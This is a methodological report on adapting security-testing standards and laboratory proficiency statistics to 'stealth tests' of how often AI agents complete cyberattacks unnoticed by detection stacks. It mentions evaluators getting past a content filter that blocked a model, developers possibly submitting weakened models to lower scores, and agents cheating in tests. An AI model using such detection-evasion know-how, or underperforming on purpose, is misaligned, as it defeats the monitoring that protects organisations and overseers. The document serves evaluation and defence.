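The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is an association of security vendors and testing laboratories, founded in 2008. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (version 1.2, 2019) covers how testers and vendors should deal with each other. It doesn't specify which malware to use or set a pass mark, and AMTSO states that following it doesn't guarantee accurate results. Anyone can suggest changes to the standard, which AMTSO reviews on a rolling six-month cycle. Laboratories now use version 1.3, but version 1.2 sets out the procedure in detail.

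The tester first notifies every vendor whose product it may test, at least five business days before the test begins. The test plan describes the purpose, the test environment (including operating system versions and patch levels), the product settings, the scoring and how the tester will choose its malware samples. It must also explain what evidence vendors will see. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester may test its product anyway.

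Each vendor then decides whether to become a "participant", at no extra charge. A participant must tell the tester about conflicts of interest, any feature that interferes with testing, and any unusual difference between the product under test and the one customers receive. This last rule targets "golden samples", versions built to do well in tests. In return, participants can check that the tester set up their product correctly and publish comments on the results. Vendors that decline are called "included" and can comment only on why they declined.

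Vendors must not change a product during the test to influence the result, although ordinary updates continue. If something looks badly wrong, such as a detection rate that falls from 90% to 0% in a month, the tester must try to contact the vendor before blaming the product. Some testers also let vendors examine the evidence and dispute individual results. The standard lets testers charge for this or not offer it.

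The published results must include the product versions, the source of funding and a description of the method detailed enough for an experienced tester to run a similar test. AMTSO then checks the test plan, the results, the comments and a signed declaration from the tester. It aims to finish within two business days of the end of the comment period, which is enough time to check whether the tester followed the procedure but not to repeat any measurements.

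Compliance doesn't require much cooperation from vendors. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records that AMTSO confirmed that a test of eight vendors' products was compliant. Only Avast and Avira became participants, so the other six vendors, including Microsoft and ESET, didn't take on the participants' duty to make declarations about their products.

#### Vendor influence

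In September 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* reports the lawsuit's main allegations, which were that vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow the standard and that they used licence terms to prevent independent comparisons of their products. AMTSO denied all the claims and pointed out that an NSS Labs employee had helped to write the standard. CrowdStrike accused NSS Labs of running a "pay-to-play" business.

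The US Justice Department then raised the question of who controlled AMTSO. American law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims, but only if they balance the interests of the groups involved. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) argues that AMTSO hadn't shown that it did this, and notes AMTSO's own admission that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The imbalance was similar in the working group behind the 2019 standard, where ten of the 15 members worked for security vendors and two for testing laboratories.

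The court dismissed NSS Labs' claims in August 2019 without ruling on the department's arguments (Baron and Larouche, 2019). NSS Labs dropped the case in December but kept the right to sue again (NSS Labs, 2019). The lawsuit therefore didn't settle whether vendors had too much influence.

AMTSO had changed its membership rules by then. Its *Policy Regarding Classes of Member* (2019) divides companies into testers and non-testers to balance their voting power. The usual definition of a tester is based on income from testing, but companies choose their own class, and one that doesn't meet the definition can still register as a tester if it gives a written reason. AMTSO publishes these choices, so critics can at least see who is voting as a tester.

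#### Applying the protocol to AI agents

In a stealth test, the AI developer has the role of the antivirus vendor, and much of the protocol still applies. A developer could read the test plan, check that the harness was running its model properly and publish comments. When a content filter stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from issuing any commands in 50 of its 70 first runs on *StealthBench*, the evaluators noticed and found another way to access the model. A duty to contact the developer would help when evaluators can't find the cause of such a failure themselves.

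Antivirus laboratories let products update during tests because customers use the updated version. Evaluators who use endpoint protection to measure an AI agent's stealth should instead block updates where possible and record any they can't block.

The incentives are also different in stealth tests. An antivirus vendor wants a high score, so its golden sample would be an unusually good product. A developer that wants to release a model with light safeguards may prefer a low stealth score, so its equivalent would be a weakened model or a harness that holds the model back. The endpoint protection vendor would probably also like a low score, because that would make its product look effective. A committee with equal numbers of AI developers and security vendors could therefore look balanced even though both groups had a reason to understate the danger. Organisations that have to defend themselves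 against these agents would need a substantial share of the votes.

### MITRE's replayed attacks

MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, also evaluates commercial security products. Its staff study how a known hacking group works and then re-enact that behaviour against each product. The latest results, published in December 2025, come from the first round to include an attack on cloud systems (MITRE, 2025). The round's two scenarios imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group.

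MITRE divides an attack into small actions called sub-steps and rates each product on every sub-step. Sophos, one of the vendors in the 2025 round, describes a system of five categories. Applied to an intruder who logs in to a research server with an employee's account, they would work roughly like this:

| Category | What the product does |
|---|---|
| Not assessed | MITRE couldn't test this sub-step on the product |
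| None | Raises no useful alert |
| General | Reports that something suspicious happened |
| Tactic | Also reports the likely purpose, such as moving from one computer to another |
| Technique | Also reports the method, such as misuse of a valid account |

The categories have changed over the years. Earlier rounds had one called "telemetry", for products that recorded an action without raising an alert. SecurityWeek reports that MITRE shifted the emphasis for 2025 to reliable alerts that give analysts useful context. An unchanged product that recorded everything but rarely raised an alert would have looked much better in an early round than in 2025, so vendors' percentages from different years aren't comparable.

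MITRE has also allowed vendors to adjust their products after a missed detection and try again. It marks these results as "configuration changes", because a vendor that has just seen the attack has a big advantage over a customer who hasn't. Cybereason, another vendor, advertises that it detected everything in 2025 without such changes.

#### False alarms and perfect scores

MITRE also tests whether products mistake harmless activity for an attack. After an earlier round based on ransomware and North Korean malware, the head of the evaluations said some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. If both rates are shares of the actions tested, these products were more likely to flag a harmless action than a hostile one.

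Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked harmless activity during one test in the 2025 round. Cybereason nevertheless claims perfect protection with no false positives. The two accounts may rely on different counts, but a customer who read only Cybereason's would get a very different impression.

MITRE dropped another test altogether. An attacker in that test altered the trust relationships between login systems, which was too hard to tell apart from an administrator's legitimate work. Stealth tests will have the same problem. If an agent's action looks exactly like normal administration, a missed detection doesn't show whether the agent was careful or the task left nothing suspicious to find.

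MITRE doesn't rank the products. TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) observes that nearly every vendor can therefore find some figure that lets it claim to have won. CrowdStrike announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives, while Sophos and Cybereason also advertised 100% detection. According to Forrester, many security professionals struggle to make sense of the results. MITRE has a good reason not to rank products, since a small company with two analysts may prefer fewer alerts and a large one more detail, but this has left much of the interpretation to vendors' marketing departments.

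Fewer vendors than usual took part in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out, saying they wanted to focus their resources on their own products and customers. This is plausible, because an evaluation takes a lot of engineers' time, but it's also what a company would say if it expected a poor result. Either way, the published results can't show how three of the best-known vendors would have done.

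#### Applying MITRE's method to AI agents

MITRE's scripted re-enactment is particularly useful for stealth tests because it serves as a reference attacker. Before testing any agents, an evaluator can run the script against its detection stack and see which steps it detects. Suppose one laboratory's stack raises an alert for 90 of 100 scripted sub-steps and another's for only 40. If the same agent then has an undetected success rate of 25% in the first laboratory and 55% in the second, the difference between the stacks is an obvious possible explanation.

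But the laboratories couldn't use the 90 and the 40 to convert one agent score into the other. The script always takes the same actions, while an agent chooses its own, and the less sensitive stack might be good at detecting the actions this agent tends to take.

Evaluators shouldn't report the percentage of sub-steps detected, as MITRE does, because agents take different numbers of actions. If one agent takes 200 actions and sets off 5 alerts, 97.5% of its actions go unnoticed. If another takes 20 actions and sets off one alert, only 95% go unnoticed, although it gave the defenders far less to notice. MITRE avoids this problem because every product faces the same list of sub-steps.

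An evaluator could use the same categories to report an agent's undetected success rate twice, once counting every alert as a detection and once counting only alerts in the "technique" category. If the two scores are 20% and 60%, the defenders usually got some warning but often had to work out for themselves what was happening.

Runs before and after a configuration change also need separate scores. If the evaluator adjusts the detection rules after the first few runs, later runs measure how well the agent does against defenders who have already studied it. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how the agent would do against a company that has never seen it.

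Because turnout was low in MITRE's 2025 round, evaluators who use Microsoft's endpoint protection in a detection stack, as Prinos and Brush did, can't look up how it performed there and have to run a reference attacker themselves. Stealth tests could also lose participants. If developers can withdraw a model without explanation, the published scores may cover only the models they were happy to have tested.

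The refusal to rank is a less useful precedent. Stealth evaluators don't have to name a winner, but they should decide before a test which score is the main one. Otherwise a developer could advertise whichever score makes its model look best. On *StealthBench*, for example, the model Trinity came first by one measure and joint last by another.

### Tests on working banks

Bank regulators' tests are closer to a real intrusion. Skilled human attackers, known as a red team, spend months trying to break into a bank's live systems while the bank's security staff go about their normal work. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. One aim was for authorities across the EU to recognise each other's tests, according to the *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025) from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

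An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has since made similar tests compulsory for important financial institutions, at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains. DORA calls them threat-led penetration tests, because they imitate attackers who are likely to target that particular institution. Each test involves several groups:

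| Group | Job | Knows about the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few of the bank's own staff, who manage the test | Yes |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside company that identifies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Yes |
| Testers (red team) | Attack the bank | Yes |
| Test managers | The authority's staff, who oversee the test | Yes |
| Defenders (blue team) | The bank's ordinary security staff | Not until the attack is over |

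The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, and the testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system. If a defender notices the attack, the control team looks for a way to continue without revealing the test to everyone else, and the test managers must approve its plan.

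The testers submit a report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders go through the testers' account and list which actions they detected at each step, along with the matching log entries. Both sides then replay the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

#### The attestation

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes the test as a way for the bank to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. The bank does not pass or fail. At the end, the authority signs an attestation, a short document confirming that the test followed the rules.

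The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) lists the contents of the attestation: the dates, the length of the attack phase, the banking functions the test covered or left out, any other authorities involved and the documents the authority examined. For tests under DORA, the attestation also has to state whether the bank used its own testers. It doesn't have to include any findings, so a bank whose defenders never detected the attack could receive much the same attestation as one whose defenders detected it on the first day.

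#### Accepting another authority's test

When a bank has its headquarters in one EU country and runs an important payment service in another, the authority in the home country normally leads the test and informs its counterpart. The second authority then has 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign its own test manager. If it observes, it receives the document that defines the scope, a summary of the test, the plan for fixing weaknesses and the attestation.

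The second authority learns a good deal from these documents, because the plan has to describe the shortcomings behind every finding. But the rules don't require the lead authority to pass on the testers' own report, which covers all the attack actions in technical detail, according to ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025). ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes the summary as a "sanitised" overview for senior managers and authorities. Test managers can also ask for reports that leave out sensitive information, including anything that would readily help someone attack the bank.

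The second authority can accept this because it knows how the lead authority worked. Both follow the same framework, the lead authority took part in every phase, and a centre at the ECB monitors whether national versions of the framework stay compatible. An authority that still has doubts can send its own test manager to the next test.

#### Applying the bank rules to AI agents

These tests still assess the defence, but they have several features that a stealth test needs. The most important is that the defenders don't know about the attack. According to the Commission, the tests are kept secret because staff who expect a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. Analysts whom an evaluator hires to watch a cyber range always expect a test.

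The defenders' report is also worth copying, because it matches each attack step with the detections and log entries. Readers can then tell whether the defenders noticed the step that mattered or something trivial.

A red team that gets a leg-up from the control team, such as a password, skips the work of obtaining it, which could have been detected. An evaluator who gives an agent similar help should therefore score that run separately. The router fault on Zero Energy accidentally gave all the agents a leg-up.

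Bank tests are too rare and too varied to produce a precise score. If a red team went unnoticed in all three scenarios, its true chance of going unnoticed in a similar scenario could still be as low as about 37%. Different banks also face different testers, who imitate different attackers on different networks. A few bank tests could help show whether scores from cyber ranges predict results in real organisations, but they couldn't replace the ranges.

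Mutual recognition only partly carries over to stealth tests. One government institute could invite another to observe a test and then attest that it had followed the agreed procedure, without handing over all its detection rules. This is nearly enough for banks, because the second authority mainly wants to know that the bank was tested properly and is fixing its weaknesses, and doesn't need to compare it with another bank.

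A stealth score is different because people will use it to compare agents, and the score depends on the detection stack even when everyone follows the procedure. An attestation for a stealth test would therefore have to identify the stack's version and report how much of a reference attack that stack detected.

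## How could laboratories check that their measurements agree?

An attestation can confirm that a laboratory followed the agreed procedure, but another laboratory following it might still get a different score. Analytical chemists check for this with interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser sends portions of the same material, such as soil containing copper, to many laboratories. Each one measures the copper, and the organiser compares the results.

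If the organiser also judges the laboratories against criteria set in advance, the exercise is a proficiency test. ISO 13528 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets out the statistics for these tests, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, contains the requirements for organisers.

### The z-score

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes proficiency-testing rounds in which the organiser first checks that the portions of test material are practically identical. Laboratories then use their everyday method, not one adapted for the test. They can't correct or withdraw a result after submitting it, because the round also tests how well they calculate and report.

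After the deadline, the organiser reveals the "assigned value", its best estimate of the right answer. It may have got this value by adding a measured amount of copper to clean soil or by asking a reference laboratory. Most organisers use the participants' consensus because they seldom have a practical alternative, although ISO sees advantages in a value that doesn't depend on the participants.

The organiser then converts each result into a z-score:

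- z = (x − xₐ) / σₚ

Here x is the laboratory's result, xₐ is the assigned value and σₚ is a standard deviation that reflects how much error users of the results can tolerate. The organiser chooses σₚ in advance. If it used the spread of the results, large errors would look normal in a round where everyone did badly. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for participants in proficiency tests (PT), gives the usual interpretation. A score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and anything further out requires action.

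Suppose the assigned undetected success rate for an AI agent is 50% and σₚ is 10 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 75% gets a z-score of 2.5, which is a warning. But z-scores are unreliable when a laboratory makes only a few runs. With ten runs, even a laboratory with a perfect set-up would be at least 30 points off about one time in nine, and would get an unwarranted call for action. Under the usual interpretation, this should happen about three times in a thousand. With 100 runs, it would almost never happen.

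The assigned value is uncertain too. Eurachem recommends a modified score if the standard uncertainty of the assigned value exceeds 0.3 times σₚ, which is 3 points in this example. A reference laboratory would need about 280 runs to stay below that limit.

### Variation within and between laboratories

The z-score shows how far one laboratory's result is from the assigned value. To find out how well a group of laboratories agrees, chemists compare repeatability with reproducibility. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions, with the same equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) describes them as the two extremes, with results varying least under repeatability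 conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

In another part of the same standard, ISO (2019) gives a simple model of a single result:

- y = m + B + e

The result y is the sum of the general average m, the laboratory's own bias B and a random error e. The variances add up in the same way:

- Reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

ISO's 2025 edition of that part mainly corrected typos and updated references.

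In an invented example, six laboratories each run the same agent 100 times and report undetected success rates of 38%, 44%, 50%, 52%, 56% and 60%. These scores have a variance of 64, or a standard deviation of 8 points. With 100 runs per laboratory, chance alone would produce a variance of about 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points. The remaining 39 is the between-laboratory variance, so the laboratories' biases have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

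If each laboratory made 400 runs instead, the chance variance would fall from 25 to about 6, but the between-laboratory variance would stay at 39. The overall standard deviation would fall from 8 points to only about 6.7, at four times the cost. The laboratories would do better to look for the cause of their biases.

Six laboratories give only a rough estimate, though. Their six scores are compatible with biases whose standard deviation is anywhere from about 0 to 19 points.

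The method also needs adapting, because ISO intends it for results on a continuous scale, such as a concentration, and a single run of an agent is either detected or undetected. Laboratories can address this by treating the percentage of undetected runs in a series as one result. The method's assumption that every laboratory measures an identical item is harder to meet, because an AI agent may behave differently every time, whereas portions of soil can be nearly identical.

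### A three-stage design for stealth tests

The following design is a new proposal derived from the chemists' methods. It starts with something identical in every laboratory, then adds the less controllable parts one at a time.

| Stage | What is the same everywhere | What a disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| Shared telemetry | The stored records of past runs | Rules, thresholds, analysts or counting |
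| Reference attacker | A scripted attack | Sensors, logging and each laboratory's own products |
| AI agent | The agent, the range and its detection stack, all pinned | The harness, access to the model or chance |

#### Shared telemetry

The organiser sends every laboratory the same stored telemetry from, say, 100 attacks, mixed with records of ordinary office work. The organiser knows exactly where the attacks are, much as someone who adds copper to clean soil knows how much is there. ISO already recognises proficiency tests in which participants receive data and interpret it.

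Each laboratory scores the telemetry twice. The first time, it uses a common rule set, for which the organiser can work out the right answer in advance. Every laboratory should match that answer exactly, and any mismatch means that somebody has mistranslated a rule, set a different threshold or counted differently. The second time, each laboratory uses its own rules and analysts. There is no single right answer, but the laboratories can see which attacks they disagree about.

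Laboratories might compare answers before the deadline. Thompson and colleagues suggest announcing that a round may contain more than one test material, so that participants can't rely on each other's results. An organiser could similarly send several versions of the telemetry.

#### Reference attacker

Each laboratory then runs the same scripted attack against its own detection stack, perhaps five times. For every action in the script, it reports whether its sensors recorded the action and whether an alert followed. Differences between the runs show how stable the stack's results are.

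The laboratory also sends the telemetry to the organiser, who applies the common rules to it. If these rules flag 90 of 100 actions in one laboratory's telemetry and only 60 in another's, the second laboratory's sensors or network must have produced different records, because the script and the rules were the same. If the common rules flag 90 in both but the laboratories' own products flag 90 and 40, the products or their settings are the likely cause. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the laboratories may have chosen different products on purpose.

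#### AI agent

Finally, each laboratory runs the reference attacker on its own copy of a pinned range to check that the alerts match those in other laboratories. Every laboratory then runs the same agent on its copy. If the alerts matched, any disagreement in the agent's results probably comes from the harness, the model version, the connection to the developer's service or chance.

The separation isn't perfect, because an AI agent may do things that the script never does, and a sensor may be faulty only for those actions. Laboratories would still need to exchange telemetry from this stage if their scores differed. But most faults should appear earlier, when they are much easier to find.

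### How many runs the agent stage needs

Even if two laboratories have identical set-ups, their scores will differ by chance. For a true rate p and n runs in each laboratory:

- Standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two laboratories each do 10 runs and the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the difference between their results is about 22 percentage points. At the 95% level, chance alone could explain a difference of up to 1.96 times that, or about 44 points. One laboratory could therefore report 30% and the other 70% even if neither made a mistake.

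Laboratories also need to know how many runs would reveal a real difference d. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect the difference four times out of five:

- Runs per laboratory ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

For a 10-point difference around 50%, the answer is about 390 runs in each laboratory. The table shows what this would cost if every run were like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168:

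| Difference to detect | Runs per laboratory | Model cost per laboratory | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 44 | $7,400 | 28 days |
| 20 points | 98 | $16,500 | 63 days |
| 10 points | 390 | $66,000 | 250 days |
| 5 points | 1,570 | $264,000 | 2.8 years |

Two laboratories would together pay about $131,000 to detect a 10-point difference. With GPT-6 Astra, which is slower and more expensive, they would pay about $335,000, and each would need almost two years of running time. These figures are rough because the total depends on the average run, not the median, and they exclude the cost of servers and staff.

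A government institute could afford this, and could finish in 25 days by running ten copies of the range at once. Human defenders would be a much bigger obstacle, because they would have to watch about 6,000 hours of attacks in each laboratory, roughly three and a half years of work for one analyst.

Showing that two laboratories agree takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference. If each makes ten runs and the scores don't differ significantly, they may have made too few runs to notice a large gap. They should decide beforehand how much disagreement is acceptable, then show that the true difference is smaller. For a limit of 10 points, each laboratory needs about 430 runs, even if there is no true difference between them.

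*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of how to detect changes in models' behaviour, uses limits of this kind. It also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Laboratories could do the same with two batches of stealth test runs from one agent. They could also switch off an important detection rule and check that the score changes.

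When more than two laboratories compare results, they need to correct for the number of comparisons. Eight laboratories form 28 pairs, so on average one or two pairs will differ "significantly" at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this across all pairs, not just the pairs a user wants to report.

### Why runs in one scenario aren't independent

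The calculation above treats every run as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for checking whether two laboratories agree on one scenario, provided earlier runs don't affect later ones. But it's badly misleading for judging how stealthy an agent is in general.

Runs in one scenario share the same network, weaknesses and detection rules. If the only route to the goal requires an action that always raises an alert, the agent will get caught in all 390 runs. It might go unnoticed in most other networks, but another 390 runs in the same scenario wouldn't reveal this.

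Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard methods for handling them to AI evaluations. If each scenario has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same scenario, then:

- Effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between runs in the same scenario (ρ) is 0.2, 390 runs in one scenario provide only about as much information about the agent's stealth across scenarios as 5 independent runs. The same 390 runs would be equivalent to about 45 independent runs if spread evenly over 10 scenarios, and about 139 if spread evenly over 39.

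Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

### Cheaper designs

As the example shows, laboratories get more information from the same number of runs by using more scenarios. The main drawback is the work of building them. The laboratories would also have more images, settings and scripts to keep identical. With only ten runs per scenario, they could tell that their overall scores differed but usually not which scenario was responsible.

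Partial credit gives more information from each run than a pass-or-fail score. On *The Last Ones*, AISI counted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. None of the seven models in that study completed the attack, even with larger budgets, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them all zero and hidden the progress.

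A stealth test could similarly report the share of the attack that an agent completes before it is first detected. If this share has a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, about 100 runs per laboratory would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, a quarter of the number needed for a yes-or-no score. But some steps matter more than others. An agent caught just before it reaches the valuable file would score almost as high as one caught just after, though only the second has succeeded. Laboratories would also have to agree on a list of steps, which is hard to write for a range like Zero Energy that has no planned route.

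Where possible, having laboratories score the same recorded attacks reveals disagreements with the fewest attacks. Suppose two laboratories each score 100 attacks, and one finds 50 undetected while the other finds 40. If they scored separate sets of attacks, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But if they scored the same set and disagreed on only 10 attacks, all detected by the second laboratory alone, chance would produce a split that one-sided only about once in 500 times. The laboratories would also know which 10 attacks to examine.

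This makes pairing ideal for shared telemetry. It helps less with live agents, because no laboratory can make an agent repeat another laboratory's run exactly. The laboratories can instead pair scenarios and starting conditions, which reduces the number of runs needed to the extent that these affect the result. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, the number needed to detect a 10-point difference falls from 390 to about 200.

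### What a laboratory should do when it disagrees

If five laboratories report undetected success rates near 50% and a sixth reports 80%, the sixth shouldn't adjust its method just to match the others. Thompson and colleagues stress that a poor score indicates a problem but doesn't identify it, and they describe a search for the problem that starts with the easiest checks.

A stealth laboratory would first check its records for errors, such as loading the wrong version of the rules or leaving out interrupted runs that the others counted. It could also look at which kinds of activity it missed. If it missed all kinds about equally, the cause is probably something that affects them all, such as an unreliable connection to the central logs. If it missed only logins, the cause is more likely to be one sensor or rule.

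If the records look fine, the laboratory would repeat the measurement and rescore telemetry from earlier rounds. If only the new telemetry gives a strange result, that telemetry probably contains something unusual. If the old telemetry also gives strange results, the laboratory has a general fault and should recheck any scores it has published since its last good round. It should also find out why its routine checks missed the fault, since regular runs of the reference attacker ought to have caught it first.

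A laboratory that disagrees with the others is sometimes right, so a majority vote can pick the wrong result. Thompson and colleagues describe cases in which most participants use a method with an unrecognised flaw, while a few use a better one and get poor scores for it. In a stealth test, five laboratories might use the same log collector, which drops some records without warning. A sixth with a different collector would detect more attacks and report a lower stealth score. It should send its evidence to the organiser, who can look up which collectors the others used.

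Laboratories will be more willing to report odd results if doing so doesn't embarrass them. Thompson and colleagues therefore identify participants only by code and don't let them publish each other's scores. This would give limited protection in a round with four government institutes, because the institutes could easily guess who was who.

### Agreement and validity

ISO distinguishes precision, which is how close results are to each other, from trueness, which is how close their average is to the true value. Every part of the three-stage design improves precision. A bias that all the laboratories share doesn't appear in the between-laboratory variance, because it moves every score in the same direction.

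Chemists can often check trueness because they can make a material with a known amount of copper. Stealth tests have no equivalent, because nobody can make a company in which an AI agent is known to have a 50% chance of going unnoticed. That chance also depends on the company, so there is no single true value.

Stealth tests are likely to share biases across laboratories. Zero Energy has no real users and, as Zorz notes, none of the old and forgotten systems that build up in most real networks. If every laboratory used a copy of it, the lack of ordinary activity could make attacks easier to notice than they would be in a busy office, and the laboratories would all understate the agent's stealth. Analysts who know that an attack is coming would also lower the stealth scores, while missing cloud security tools might raise them. It's hard to say whether the scores would end up too low or too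 high, and even perfect agreement between the laboratories wouldn't settle that.

Laboratories need tests on real networks to show that the range's results are valid. The safest way to begin is probably to run the scripted attacker, not an AI agent, in organisations that agree to it and don't warn their security staff. Suppose that defenders on the range notice the script in 18 of 20 attempts, but security teams using the same products in 20 real organisations notice it in only 8. The range would then greatly overstate how often real defenders notice the script, even if every laboratory's copy gave the same result. A close match would be encouraging, but only for the actions in the script. An AI agent could still find a route that defenders notice on the range but miss in real companies.

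## What should a shared report contain?

A second laboratory may read a stealth report to find out what the score means, or because it wants to repeat the test. For either purpose it needs at least these fields:

- Evaluator: who ran the test, who paid for it and what ties they have to the model's developer
- Scenario: the range and its version, the agent's goal and its starting access
- Detection stack: sensors, products, analysts and any active defender, with an identifier for the rule set and its thresholds
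- Definition of detection: the event that makes a run count as detected
- Counts: the numerator and denominator behind every percentage
- Excluded runs: how many, and why
- False alarms: how often the same stack raised alerts on harmless activity
- Harness and budget: the harness version, the token and time limits, and internet access
- Model: the exact version, test dates, reasoning effort and which safeguards were on
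- Results per run: one line for each attempt
- Uncertainty: a confidence interval for the main score
- Known faults: anything that made the test easier, harder or less reliable than intended

About half of this list would apply to any AI evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators share at least their intent, method, model settings, limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and conflicts of interest. A report on a stealth test also has to describe the defenders, which most AI evaluations don't have.

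Counts are more useful than percentages because readers can turn them into whichever measure they need. *StealthBench* publishes its safe success rate and a "reckless solve rate", the share of valid runs that the agent solved but the judges marked as failed. The two add up to the overall solve rate. Readers who also have the underlying counts can calculate both undetected success and stealth among successes.

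Exclusions can change a score without anyone noticing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. Its success rate is 100% (11 of 11) if that run is excluded and 92% (11 of 12) if it counts as a failure. *StealthBench*'s rule is to drop crashes and network timeouts from every denominator but count a run that reaches the step limit as a failure. Evaluators also need a rule for cheating. CAISI has found it in agent tests often enough to build a tool that searches old transcripts for it.

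The definition of detection should also cover unusual cases. If a *StealthBench* judge returns an unreadable answer, the benchmark records a stealth failure with a score of zero. This is a cautious choice for a safety test, but an unreliable judge then makes an agent look less stealthy. If an AI system judges detection, the report should therefore include that system's version and instructions.

A shared report should include the result of each run so that readers can check the rest of the report. The set-up section of *StealthBench* describes five passes through 14 scenarios for each of eight models, or 560 runs, but its results cover 771. Claude Opus 4.8 has 117 valid runs and GPT-5.6 Sol only 69. If the additional runs were mostly in easy scenarios, they would make the models that got them look better than they are. Readers can check this because the benchmark's transcripts and judge verdicts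 are public.

Adding a confidence interval takes little work. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Stealth tests usually have far fewer than 100 runs, so their intervals are wider.

### An invented record

This record describes the invented test with 20 attempts and two rule sets, with some details added:

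| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Laboratory 1; developer gave free access, no payment |
| Scenario | Research-server range, version 2.1; goal is one file; starts with an employee's account |
| Detection stack | Central log monitoring; rule set B, commit 4f2c; no analyst or active defender |
| Definition of detection | Any alert caused by the agent before it read the file |
| Main score | Undetected success rate: 3 of 20 runs, or 15% |
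| Uncertainty | 95% interval: 5% to 36% |
| Other counts | Reached the goal: 12 of 20; undetected success under the older rule set A: 6 of 20 |
| Excluded runs | 2 of 22; log collector stopped |
| False alarms | 14 per simulated working day (rule set A: 3) |
| Harness and budget | Harness 1.4; 50 million tokens read and written; no internet |
| Model | Model M, build 0911; tested 3–9 November; hacking safeguards off |
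| Results per run | Attached file, 22 rows |
| Known faults | Research server's clock four minutes slow |

Suppose the laboratory tested an older model in the spring with rule set A, and it got through unnoticed in 6 of 20 runs, or 30%. The entry for other counts shows that the new model also scores 30% under those rules, so its lower headline score comes entirely from the change of rules. A reader who sees only the two headline scores will conclude that the new model is half as likely to go unnoticed, and its developer might cite the drop as a reason for lighter safeguards.

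The two models may still differ in stealth, because 6 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. But these figures don't support a claim that safety has improved. Many companies probably wouldn't want rule set B, because it raises nearly five times as many false alarms as rule set A.

Readers can calculate how much the two excluded runs could change the score. It would be 5 of 22 (23%) if both would have been undetected successes, and 3 of 22 (14%) if neither would have been. The slow clock affects detection times but not the main score, unless the laboratory used that clock to decide whether an alert came before the agent read the file.

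### Formats that already exist

The most obvious starting point for a template is NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model set tasks and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The guide published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST has meanwhile moved on to another subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, seeks comments until 22 February on draft guidance about how much AI improves what people can do. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI.)

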